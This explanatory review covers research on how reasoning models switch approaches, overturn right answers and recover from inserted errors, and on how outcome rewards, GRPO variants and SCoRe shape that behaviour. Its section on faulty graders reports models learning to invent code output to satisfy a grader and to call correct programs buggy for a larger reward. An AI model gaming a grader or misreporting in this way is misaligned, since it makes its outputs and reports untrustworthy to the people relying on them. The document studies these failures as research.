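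Continuing from earlier work beat restarting in all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, with a median advantage of 31 points. These cases favour continuing, because Bulut selected them for having a late point from which continuations usually succeeded. They belonged to a group of 13, and in 11 of those a fresh attempt with a larger budget also reached a 75% success rate, so the earlier work had mostly reduced the budget needed to find the solution.

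If abandoned thoughts behave the same way, dropping a good one will more often waste tokens than prevent the model from reaching the correct answer. However, Bulut cut traces at fixed lengths, not at the points where models changed approach.

There is even less evidence from programming. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) reports that four reasoning models wrote code about as accurately from the first half of their stored reasoning as from all of it. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on one benchmark, accuracy was 79.1% with half the trace and 78.7% with all of it. This suggests that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the models had dropped approaches that would have worked, because the reasoning was cut at the halfway point regardless of what the model was doing.

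### Checking abandoned lines exactly

For some puzzles, a program can check whether a solution was still reachable when the model changed course. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for logic-grid puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A language model first translated each step of a reasoning trace into a standard form. A program then tracked what the reasoning model had established and checked which lines could still succeed.

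One of their traces starts with 2, 2, 3 and 3. The model suggests making 8 and multiplying by 3, which works, since (2 × 3 + 2) × 3 = 24. Dropping that idea would abandon a viable line. If the model had instead divided 3 by 3, it would have 1, 2 and 2 left, which can't make 24, so dropping that line would be sensible.

In traces from Qwen3-8B, half of the switches signalled by a marker word abandoned a line that could no longer succeed. The other half abandoned a line that still could, but these switches were not necessarily all premature. A solution is always reachable from the starting position, so a line can count as viable before the model has made any progress. Only 3.3% of the steps containing a switching word met ARBOR's stricter definitions of abandoning a viable line or an achievable subgoal.

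After abandoning a viable line, the model used a median of 20.8% of the trace's tokens elsewhere before it returned or the trace ended. But traces with such an abandonment had almost the same odds of ending in a wrong answer as other traces of the same length on the same type of task (odds ratio 1.07). The model usually returned to the line or reached the answer by another route. Adjusting for length may hide some harm, because abandoning a good line can make a trace longer.

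ARBOR also counts cases in which the model abandons a complete, correct solution. Between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained such a solution, depending on the task. Most traces that failed after abandoning one ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. Some of what looks like underthinking in wrong responses may therefore be second-guessing.

The pattern seems to persist in larger models of the same family. On matched questions, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters abandoned viable lines at about the same rate per step. The individual labels are uncertain, though. Human annotators confirmed only 14 of 44 flagged abandonments, partly because the text rarely shows whether a line was still workable. The method also works only on problems with a finite set of possibilities that a program can search, which excludes much of the mathematics on which the original claim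 was based.

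## Does training reward changing course over sustained checking?

An outcome reward does not specifically favour changing course. It reinforces everything in a successful trace, including switches that didn't help, and penalises everything in a failed one, including sound work. Over many traces, though, harmful switches appear more often in failures than in successes, so training should still discourage them. In the experiments so far, reinforcement learning mostly improved first answers, and in one setting it taught a model to stop revising them. The examples a model imitates have a clearer effect on how much it rechecks and how readily it drops a right answer.

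### How one reward spreads over a whole trace

Many reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, learned through a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It treats the model's attempts at one problem as a group and compares each attempt's reward, usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the rest. If trace $i$ earns $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the trace's advantage is

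$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed. A positive advantage makes all of the tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the earlier question about multiples of 3 and 5, whose answer is 41. Two attempts are right, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

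| Trace | Final answer | Tokens | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem directly and checks once | 41 | 500 | +1 |
| Switches method six times, then reaches the answer | 41 | 4,000 | +1 |
| Derives 41, then overturns it | 47 | 1,000 | −1 |
| Drops a sound method, keeps switching, then guesses | 50 | 8,000 | −1 |

In the trace with six switches, training makes all six more probable, including those that led nowhere. In the trace that overturns its answer, training makes the correct derivation of 41 less probable, along with the mistake that followed. In the trace that ends in a guess, training penalizes the model equally for the sound beginning and for abandoning it.

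These errors partly cancel out over many traces. Suppose many traces begin with the same sound step, and half of them then switch to another method. If 70% of those that carry on succeed, against 40% of those that switch, the average is 55%. Carrying on therefore has a success rate 15 percentage points above average, and switching 15 points below. Training still reinforces each switch that succeeds, but the penalties for failed switches outweigh this, so the model switches less often at that point. Misplaced credit makes learning slower and noisier without biasing it towards switching.

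An outcome reward can favour leaving a sound method if the model is bad at carrying it out. It also has little effect on switches that only waste tokens. In ARBOR's puzzles, dropping a workable line barely changed the odds of success among traces of equal length, so an outcome reward would do little to keep a model on a good line. If every trace in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the reward doesn't train a model that works out 2 + 3 thirteen times to stop sooner.

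Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, provide some experimental support for the idea that outcome rewards can fail to shape a model's working. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small conventional model, on 40 tasks. To measure how much its answers depended on its working, they cut the working short at different points and checked whether the model still favoured the same answer. Training improved accuracy, but in 19 of the tasks the answers came to depend less on the working. Where the working ended up with little influence, training the model to answer without any gave similar results. Text that doesn't affect the answer doesn't affect the reward either, so a habit of writing "Alternatively" in such text could survive training whether or not it was useful.

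Credit is harder to assign when a task has many stages. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies search agents, which look things up many times before answering. A failed search may start with useful queries, but outcome-only training penalises them as much as the mistake that made the search fail. *TRACE* instead scores each step separately. A frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer given everything the agent has found so far, and a step earns credit if it raises that probability. In the basic form of the method, the total credit depends only on the estimates at the start and end of the search, so adding unnecessary steps doesn't increase it.

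This training raised Qwen3-4B's score on a benchmark of hard search questions from 7.2 to 35.6. The baseline is the untrained model, so the gain includes whatever an ordinary outcome reward would have added.

### Longer failures can get lighter penalties

The original GRPO formula also divides each trace's contribution by its number of tokens. If two traces are both wrong, the longer one therefore gets a lighter penalty per token, as Liu and colleagues described in the 2025 paper that introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO. In the example above, the −1 is spread over 1,000 tokens in the trace that overturned 41 and over 8,000 in the one that kept switching, so each token in the longer trace gets an eighth of the penalty. When both traces are right, the shorter one gets more reward per token. Each token in the 500-token solution gets eight times the reward of a token in the 4,000-token one.

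So dividing by length weakens both the penalty for switching in long failures and the reward for switching in long successes. The AIME 2024 figures from the original underthinking paper allow a rough estimate of the net effect. Wrong responses were 3.25 times as long as right ones and contained about 5.2 times as many switches. With equal numbers of right and wrong traces, the total penalty on switches would be 5.2 times the total reward. Dividing by length reduces this to 5.2 ÷ 3.25, or 1.6 times. Training would still discourage switching, but much less strongly. This calculation can't predict what a real training run would do, because the AIME figures pool problems of different difficulty, while GRPO compares traces on the same problem.

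Several newer methods have removed the division, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO, a variant that gives every token the same weight, whichever trace it comes from. DAPO's approach is now the default in TRL, an open-source training library. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used TRL to study faulty graders in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They found DAPO's approach slightly better than the original GRPO and got similar results with Dr. GRPO. But they were training models to do arithmetic in at most 2,048 tokens, which left little room for differences in length to matter. Some researchers still use the division, including Tao and colleagues, who average over the tokens in each trace.

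### Rewarding progress within a trace

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tried to reward the parts of a trace that bring the model closer to the answer. They divided the trace into episodes at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", so both a recheck and a change of method started a new episode. They measured the model's chance of success after a given episode by stopping it there and making it answer immediately.

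Let $J_j$ be that chance at point $j$, and let $J^*_j$ be the chance that the best achievable model would have with the same number of episodes. The cumulative regret over $k$ points is

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left(J^*_j - J_j\right)\right],$$

which is the total shortfall along the trace, averaged over many traces.

For example, suppose the best achievable model is always right. A trace whose chance of success climbs from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100% has a regret of 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5. A trace that stays at zero for three episodes and then finds the answer has a regret of 3, although both traces get the same outcome reward.

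Qu and colleagues tested whether long traces make steady progress. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024 and a selection of Olympiad-style problems, and cut them after successive episodes. At each cut, the model answered either once or up to eight times, with the most common answer taken as final.

Accuracy rose steadily in traces with 6 to 10 episodes, where further reasoning helped more than voting did. In traces with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell, and voting after fewer episodes gave better results for the same computation.

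Longer traces tend to come from harder problems, which could explain their lower accuracy. Difficulty doesn't explain why voting did better on the same traces, so the later episodes seem to have been a poor use of computation. A further comparison, with a conventional model that answered directly, is less convincing because it counted that model as successful if any of up to 32 attempts was right, which is easier than settling on one answer.

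This test can't establish the paper's claim that outcome rewards caused the lack of progress. The distilled model wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, and any habits it learned from R1 could have come from R1's reinforcement learning or from the examples R1 was trained to imitate.

The proposed remedy keeps the outcome reward and adds a bonus for progress. An episode that changes the chance of success from $J_{j-1}$ to $J_j$ receives a bonus proportional to $J_j-J_{j-1}$. If a model derives the correct answer, 41, and then overturns it, the derivation gets a large bonus and the reversal gets an equally large penalty. A recheck that leaves the chance of success unchanged gets no bonus.

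The reinforcement learning version approximates this bonus by comparing samples. The model writes part of a trace and stops after a random number of episodes. From that point, half of the new samples answer immediately and the other half continue reasoning. Training compares all of them as one group, so it rewards further reasoning only if that does better than answering immediately.

This should work better against second-guessing than against underthinking. Like other measures based on immediate answers, the bonus gives little credit to an unfinished method, so the model would lose almost no reward by dropping a sound one early.

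The gains were small. This table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Starting model | Before | After GRPO | After training with the progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

The paper correctly describes these improvements as two to three times GRPO's, but the difference is only about one percentage point. The models also matched GRPO's accuracy with 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. Shorter traces weren't enough by themselves, since a simple length penalty reduced DeepScaleR's average to 50.8%.

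The token limit during training matters too. DeepScaleR's training began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which was later raised to 16,000. In the first phase, accuracy rose while the traces became shorter. Qu and colleagues found that the model from the end of that phase had lower regret than the later one at nearly every length they tested. A trace that hits the limit before reaching an answer gets no reward, so even a plain outcome reward discourages wandering when the limit is low.

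### What models learn from examples of reflection

Kang and colleagues also tested how models are affected by the number of reflections in the long traces they are trained to imitate. They collected successful traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that stated the right answer more than six times. They made six copies of each trace, cut at the first through sixth candidate answers, and had the model that wrote the trace finish each copy with a final reply.

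This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the one with the longest covered 3,405. The researchers trained two conventional models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set.

With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models trained on the longest examples wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace than those trained on the shortest. Their final accuracy was 4.05 points higher on average, but 3.75 points of that gain came from more accurate first answers and only 0.3 points came from the extra reflection.

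The models had therefore learned to recheck much more, but the rechecking itself brought almost no benefit. Kang and colleagues suggest that long examples improve first answers by showing the model more ways to solve each problem. That would explain why developers might keep such examples even though they also teach wasteful rechecking.

Training on more examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting their own wrong answers. For about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed a right one. They trained Llama and Qwen models on mixtures in which the corrective traces made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples. After a trained model stated a wrong answer, its next candidate was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time for Llama and 3.6% to 4.6% for Qwen. Neither rate increased with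 the share of corrective examples, and the Qwen rate was lowest when every example contained a correction.

Imitating corrections can also make a model worse at keeping right answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a conventional Google model, solve a problem and then review its solution.

The published figures imply that the untrained model had a corruption rate of 30%. Training it to imitate only successful corrections raised the rate to 35%. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right lowered the corruption rate to 4%, but the repair rate also fell, from 12% to 6%, because the model had become less likely to change any answer, including wrong ones. Kang and colleagues' experiment with corrective examples measured repairs, so it doesn't rule out a similar effect on the corruption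 rate.

### What changed during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also seems to work mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two MiroMind-M1 models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points, and reflection contributed only another 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

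These figures may slightly understate the improvement in reflection, because better first answers leave fewer errors to correct. Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and reflection repairs 10% of the wrong answers and corrupts 1% of the right ones. Reflection then adds 3.4 percentage points to accuracy. If the first answers are right 70% of the time and both rates stay the same, reflection adds only 2.3 points. A model that gets the same benefit from reflection after its first answers improve must have become better at repairing wrong answers or at keeping right ones.

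Kumar and colleagues tracked answer changes directly. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each problem and rewarded only the correctness of the second. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon learned to leave many answers unchanged. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by fixing a wrong answer or by getting the answer right on the first attempt and repeating it. Training favored the second strategy, which left no incentive to learn how to correct mistakes.

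This is good evidence that outcome rewards don't inevitably encourage changes of answer. But it comes from a conventional model with a fixed second attempt, whereas a reasoning model can either stop or continue. R1-Zero could do this, and it used "wait" more as training went on. That suggests more rechecking, or at least more of the language of rechecking, but it doesn't show that the model changed its answer more often.

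Traces don't always keep getting longer during training either. In Qu and colleagues' GRPO run on competition problems, average length rose at first and then fluctuated around 5,000 tokens. None of these measurements counts thought switches, so they are better evidence about rechecking and changes of answer than about underthinking.

### Rewarding corrections directly

Kumar and colleagues then designed a method, SCoRe, to prevent the model from settling into simply repeating its first answer. It trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempt while its first attempts stay close to those of the original model, which ensures that there are still mistakes to fix. In the second, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second of

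$$\alpha(r_2-r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two attempts and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If $\alpha$ is 2, correcting a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, spoiling a right one costs 2, and leaving the correctness unchanged earns no bonus.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Corruption rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
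| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30% | 10% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

Although the bonus rewards corrections, the model mainly learned to keep its right answers. Before training, the second attempt was 11.2 points less accurate than the first, and afterwards it was 4.4 points more accurate. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

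The bonus also accounted for only part of the method's success. Without it, the second attempt still improved on the first by 2.6 points. Skipping the first stage left an improvement of 2.2 points.

The bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong. With $\alpha$ at 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. There is no sign of this, since first attempts became more accurate.

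The results in programming were more balanced. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of coding tasks and tested it on another. Its corruption rate fell from 9% to 6%, and its repair rate rose from 17% to 32%.

SCoRe's results show that training can sharply reduce the loss of right answers without making a model worse at correcting wrong ones. But they don't transfer directly to second-guessing inside a trace. Before the second attempt, the model reads an instruction that there might be an error, which probably explains some of the original model's very high rate of changing right answers to wrong ones. The method also covers only one round of review, whereas a reasoning model may return to its answer many times.

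### When the answer key is wrong

Training can also reward a wrong answer when the answer key is wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model went back and forth between two answers during training. In one example, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, which it finally submitted. Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key wrongly listed it.

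Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels. In the triangle example, its researchers traced the answer to an internal feature that makes the model more likely to write "48". The feature was active in the text of the problem, before any working, so the model had probably memorised the wrong answer. Anthropic discusses the traces in the system card's chapter on model welfare because they often sound distressed. It did not see this kind of distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use.

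In the triangle trace, the model repeatedly works out the right answer and then replaces it with a memorised wrong one. These right-to-wrong flips don't come from a faulty check. Dang and colleagues linked longer rechecking to a similar conflict between a first guess and a worked answer, though here training seems to have supplied the guess.

A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did the same thing less often. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page summarising that model's system card, reports a rate of about 0.01% of transcripts, roughly 70% lower than for Opus 4.6, which implies about 0.03% for the older model. In one example, the model repeatedly writes the wrong variable name in code, so the behaviour is not limited to numerical answers. The model usually recovers and finishes the task. The summary doesn't give a cause, and wrong labels may not explain every case.

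A faulty grader can affect a whole training run, not just one problem as a wrong label does. Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimals with deliberately faulty graders. Graders that rejected some right answers mostly slowed learning. Even when a grader rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to write in Chinese and then improved.

Graders that accepted wrong answers hurt accuracy more. With a grader that accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy leveled off too early. With one that accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned to write code and make up its output.

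A grader's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training with it went. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer errors at first, but training with it went worse. The models may have learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

These experiments didn't measure reflection, but a similar fault could in principle reward second-guessing. If a grader searched the whole trace for the right number instead of checking only the final answer, it would give full marks to a trace that reached the correct answer, 41, but ended with 47. Training would do nothing to discourage the reversal, and it might encourage models to mention as many candidate answers as possible.

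### When training pays too much for doubt

Training can also produce unwarranted doubt even when every label is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge whether programs were correct or buggy. To earn the reward for "buggy", a model had to supply an input on which the program failed. A verdict of "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check.

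The balance between the two rewards strongly affected how many correct programs the models accepted as correct. Before training, they accepted 80% and 74%. When a bug report on a buggy program was worth about twice as much on average as a verdict of "correct", those shares barely changed, to 79% and 78%. When it was worth three times as much, the shares fell to 45% and 52%.

Correct programs have no bugs to find, so the models could never earn the larger reward on them. The models had learned to say "buggy" on the buggy programs, and they came to say it on correct ones too. In another run, training one model only on buggy programs reduced the share of correct programs it recognised from 80% to zero. Each result comes from a single run and concerns other people's programs, but a model that practised only on flawed solutions might similarly come to judge its own correct solutions to be flawed.

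*Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), which Bottman and Oblomkov cite, seems at first to show something similar. It describes training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to recognise false mathematical statements, because such models often "prove" whatever a user asks them to. The training set contained equal numbers of true statements and subtly altered false ones, and the model earned a reward for each correct verdict. After training, it called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

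The comparison is misleading because the original model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 38% of all the test statements, compared with only 0.25% after training. The published figures imply that the share of true statements the model accepted also rose, from 21.0% to 48.5%. Among true statements that received a verdict, the share it called false fell from about 65% to 52%.

The same reward had very different side effects in two training runs. In the final run, the median response shortened slightly, from about 19,200 tokens to 18,300, and accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 69.2% to 65.0%, which could be chance. In an earlier run with a smaller training set, the median response grew to about 24,600 tokens and AIME accuracy fell to 40.0%. The amount of training data may have caused the difference, but with only one run of each kind, it could also be ordinary variation between runs.

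## When is changing course the right choice?

Changing course makes sense when a new line offers a better chance of success relative to the tokens it needs than the current one. Models sometimes abandon lines that need only a little more work, and they often continue with a bad line that researchers have inserted into their reasoning. How well they recover depends heavily on what the researchers insert and where.

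### A rule for switching

Suppose the current line has a chance $p$ of reaching the right answer and needs $n$ more tokens, while a fresh line has a chance $q$ and needs $m$ tokens. The model tries one line and turns to the other only if the first fails. On average, continuing first takes $n+(1-p)m$ tokens and switching first takes $m+(1-q)n$. Continuing is therefore cheaper when

$$\frac{p}{n} > \frac{q}{m}.$$

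By this standard, a switch is premature if the abandoned line had a better chance of success per token than the new one, counting only the tokens each still needed.

In the earlier question about multiples of 3 and 5, the model has worked out that six numbers in each block of 15 qualify. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing correctly in 60 more tokens, while a fresh method has an 80% chance and takes 160. The chance of success per 100 tokens is then 1.5 for continuing and 0.5 for switching, so switching would be wrong. If the model tries the second option whenever the first fails, it uses 76 tokens on average when it continues first and 172 when it switches first.

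Suppose instead that the model is listing the numbers one by one, with 400 tokens to go and a 60% chance of avoiding a slip. The ratio for this line is 0.15, so the model should switch to the fresh method even though the list would probably work. Switching takes 240 tokens on average, compared with 464 for finishing the list first.

This rule is an illustration, not an established test for reasoning models, but it resembles a rule from foraging research. *Information Farming* (2026) describes the marginal value theorem, which predicts that a forager leaves a patch once the expected gain from staying falls below the average gain available elsewhere.

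### What changes when the assumptions fail

The rule assumes a fixed budget with room for both lines. Suppose only 450 tokens remain, the current line has a 30% chance and needs 100, and a fresh line has an 80% chance and needs 400. The current line has the better ratio, but the model doesn't have enough tokens to try both, so it should switch. According to Jain and Vedam (2026) in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, restarting is better in a single choice of this kind if and only if a fresh attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget. If tokens are practically unlimited, the model can try both lines in either order, so a premature switch only delays the answer.

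The rule also assumes that the model knows the chances. In practice the model has to infer them from a trace that hasn't produced an answer yet. The lack of an answer is a reason to continue if the method takes a long time to work, but a reason to switch if it works either quickly or never. Jain and Vedam prove that no rule based only on the lack of success so far can make the best choice in both cases.

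No fixed cutoff is always best. If every attempt succeeds one step after the cutoff, restarting there guarantees failure. But if half of attempts succeed exactly at the cutoff and the rest never do, a budget that allows two tries raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) summarises a classic result by Luby and colleagues that a fixed cutoff is optimal for a randomised algorithm whose distribution of running times is known. A model facing a new problem doesn't know that distribution.

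Even an accurate warning that the current attempt will fail doesn't justify restarting unless fresh attempts succeed often enough. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts would fail, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the failing attempts and 90% of the successful ones. It stops 45 attempts that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If fresh attempts never succeed, the restarts lose 5 right answers. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, the 50 restarts produce 40 right answers, a net gain of 35. Jain and Vedam calculate the same range for a monitor with 90% accuracy.

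Finally, the rule assumes that the model learns nothing from the failed line. A failed line can leave partial results that make the next one less work. It can also show that the problem is harder than it looked, in which case the next line is less likely to succeed too. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of useful partial results from coding agents, which work on software over many steps. Restarting flagged attempts from nothing barely changed the share of issues solved, from 66.6% to 66.8%, but letting the new attempt reuse earlier edits raised it to 71.8%. Switching lines inside a trace is closer to reusing edits, because everything the model has written, including its mistakes, stays in its context.

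### Continuing and restarting in practice

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, apply a similar rule to whole attempts. They gave four recent models 57 Olympiad-level proof problems and divided the work into blocks of 200,000 tokens. If $s(k)$ is the chance of solving a problem within $k$ blocks, their rule continues an unfinished attempt for another block when

$$s(k+1)-s(k) > (1-s(k))\,s(1).$$

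Dividing both sides by $1-s(k)$ compares the chance that an unfinished attempt succeeds in its next block with the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds in its first block. Both options use the same number of tokens, so the comparison is per token. But looking only one block ahead can undervalue a slow line. An attempt certain to succeed in exactly two more blocks would seem worthless, because it has no chance of succeeding in the next one.

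Always restarting worked better than always continuing for Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.5, but worse for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The rule did slightly better on average than choosing the better of these two strategies for each model in hindsight, losing 1.50 solved attempts per decision point instead of 1.79.

The researchers also gave the models a correct proof outline of at most 25 words to see how much work remained once a model had the right idea. Opus completed 113 of 171 proofs within one block of 200,000 tokens, and 40 of the remaining 58 within eight blocks. GPT-5.5 completed 162 in the first block. A long unfinished attempt is therefore a weaker sign of a bad idea for Opus than for GPT-5.5.

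In programming, continuing is nearly always better than starting over. Srinivasan and colleagues used 147,002 runs by coding agents to simulate a monitor that restarts unpromising attempts. Continuing solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold. After 20,000 tokens, their neural monitor was no better than chance at telling successful from failed attempts at the same issue (AUC 0.50). Bulut found much the same for the openings of mathematical traces. In the coding runs, restarts guided by a monitor still beat random restarts by up to 2 percentage points, but almost entirely because the monitor avoided interrupting work on easy issues.

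These results concern restarts that discard all earlier work, so they don't show that a model should never change method within a trace. They do suggest that an unpromising start is a poor reason to abandon an approach.

### Staying with a bad line

The opposite of underthinking is carrying on with a line that deserves to be dropped. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this by writing the beginning of a model's reasoning for it. They inserted one of four kinds of text:

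- rambling with no information about the problem;
- reasoning about an unrelated question;
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- a wrong solution to the right question.

The model could then continue with no length limit. The main tests used five distilled R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming questions. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, equivalent to a drop from 80% to about 6%.

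Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. When the inserted text was the first tenth of an unrelated trace, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, although the larger models were better at the same questions without the inserted text. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70B model's failures and found that in 28 it continued the unrelated line of reasoning. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check a detail within that line.

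The models could usually recognise the unrelated text as unhelpful when asked to judge it, but wrong solutions were much harder to spot. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a complete wrong solution, or after a complete solution to the altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but accuracy was still no more than about half its normal level. Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

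A model solving a polynomial problem is unlikely to start discussing photosynthesis on its own, so these tests don't show how often models continue with bad lines of reasoning they produced themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that studying natural mistakes would better reflect everyday use, but such mistakes are hard to find and even to define.

### Why models recover in other experiments

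Recovery looks much better in other experiments. Silver and colleagues had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, changed one detail, such as a decimal point or an operation, and let the model finish. They repeated the test with openings written by a different model. The table gives accuracy on grade-school word problems.

| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
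|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

R1 recovered from most of the errors, while Command R7B, a small conventional model, rarely did. QwQ recovered far more often when the error was in its own writing than when it was in an unfamiliar style, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual self-checking. The text that Yang and colleagues inserted came mostly from other traces by distilled R1 models, so style probably explains less of the damage in their experiments.

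The size of the error is a more likely explanation. A changed number usually contradicts the question or a nearby step, and Silver and colleagues warn that such errors may be easy to notice. A complete solution to a slightly different question can be internally consistent, so the model has to reread the original question to find the error. Many of Yang and colleagues' full-length insertions also ended with a final answer, which leaves the model little reason to continue.

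The position of the unrelated text also matters. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested nearly always recovered from it, but it came after some of their own correct reasoning, whereas Yang and colleagues put it at the very start. A model that has already made progress can return to its earlier reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues also used problems the models could already solve, which makes recovery easier.

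A wrong first step is sometimes less damaging. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of questions with deliberately flawed first steps. The eight open-weight models tested on it lost at most 11.4% of accuracy, and Qwen3-235B lost none.

Models can correct an error without saying so. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models explicitly corrected an inserted error in 27% of continuations, and in others they reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Counting words like "wait" would miss these recoveries.

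Training on flawed openings might help models recover from wrong steps, but the evidence is weak. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) inserted one wrong step into Qwen3-4B's working on 100 problems. The model solved 20 before training, 19 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 24 after training that included flawed openings. With so few problems, these differences could all be due to chance.

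### Settling early is not the same as clinging

*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, posted in June 2026, measures how much a model varies across repeated runs, not whether it clings to an early idea. The abstract describes AI agents that settle on one reading of the evidence and spend the rest of the run defending it, but the full text is more cautious. Mehta and Datta (2026), researchers at the data company Snowflake, ran Llama-3.1-70B, a conventional model with search tools, ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its activations across runs. When the activations were more alike at the fourth step, the lengths of the runs varied less (a correlation of −0.35).

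Similar runs may have found the same documents, and this explained much of the correlation. Runs that settled on right answers also looked much like runs that settled on wrong ones. Mehta and Datta say that they never directly observed an agent rejecting a correction and that their measure can't show that settling was premature.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) comes closer, because it follows individual reasoning traces. The researchers scored the answer options at five points in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of wrong answers, the wrong option had the highest score by the midpoint and kept it to the end. But a model may also settle early on right answers, and staying with those would be sensible.

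Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in AIME traces. They made the model answer straight after its first thought. When that answer was wrong, the model's final accuracy was about 40% lower, though some of these first thoughts may have been sound but unfinished.

Models may cling to a first guess because they write each new token to fit the text before it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes this as "hypothesis lock-in", in which sampling an initial guess makes later reasoning that contradicts it improbable. This account is idealised, and it must be incomplete because Dang and colleagues found that models recheck for longer when their working conflicts with their first guess.

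### How one model can make both mistakes

A model may leave a line too early because it underestimates the line's chances, or stay too long because it overestimates them. If its estimates are unreliable, it can make both mistakes. Suppose it meets 100 sound lines and 100 hopeless ones and judges 80% of each kind correctly. It then drops 20 sound lines and keeps 20 hopeless ones. Making it switch less often might save 10 of those sound lines but keep another 15 hopeless ones, which is why suppressing switches can also lower accuracy. To reduce both mistakes at once, the model has to get better at telling sound lines from hopeless ones.

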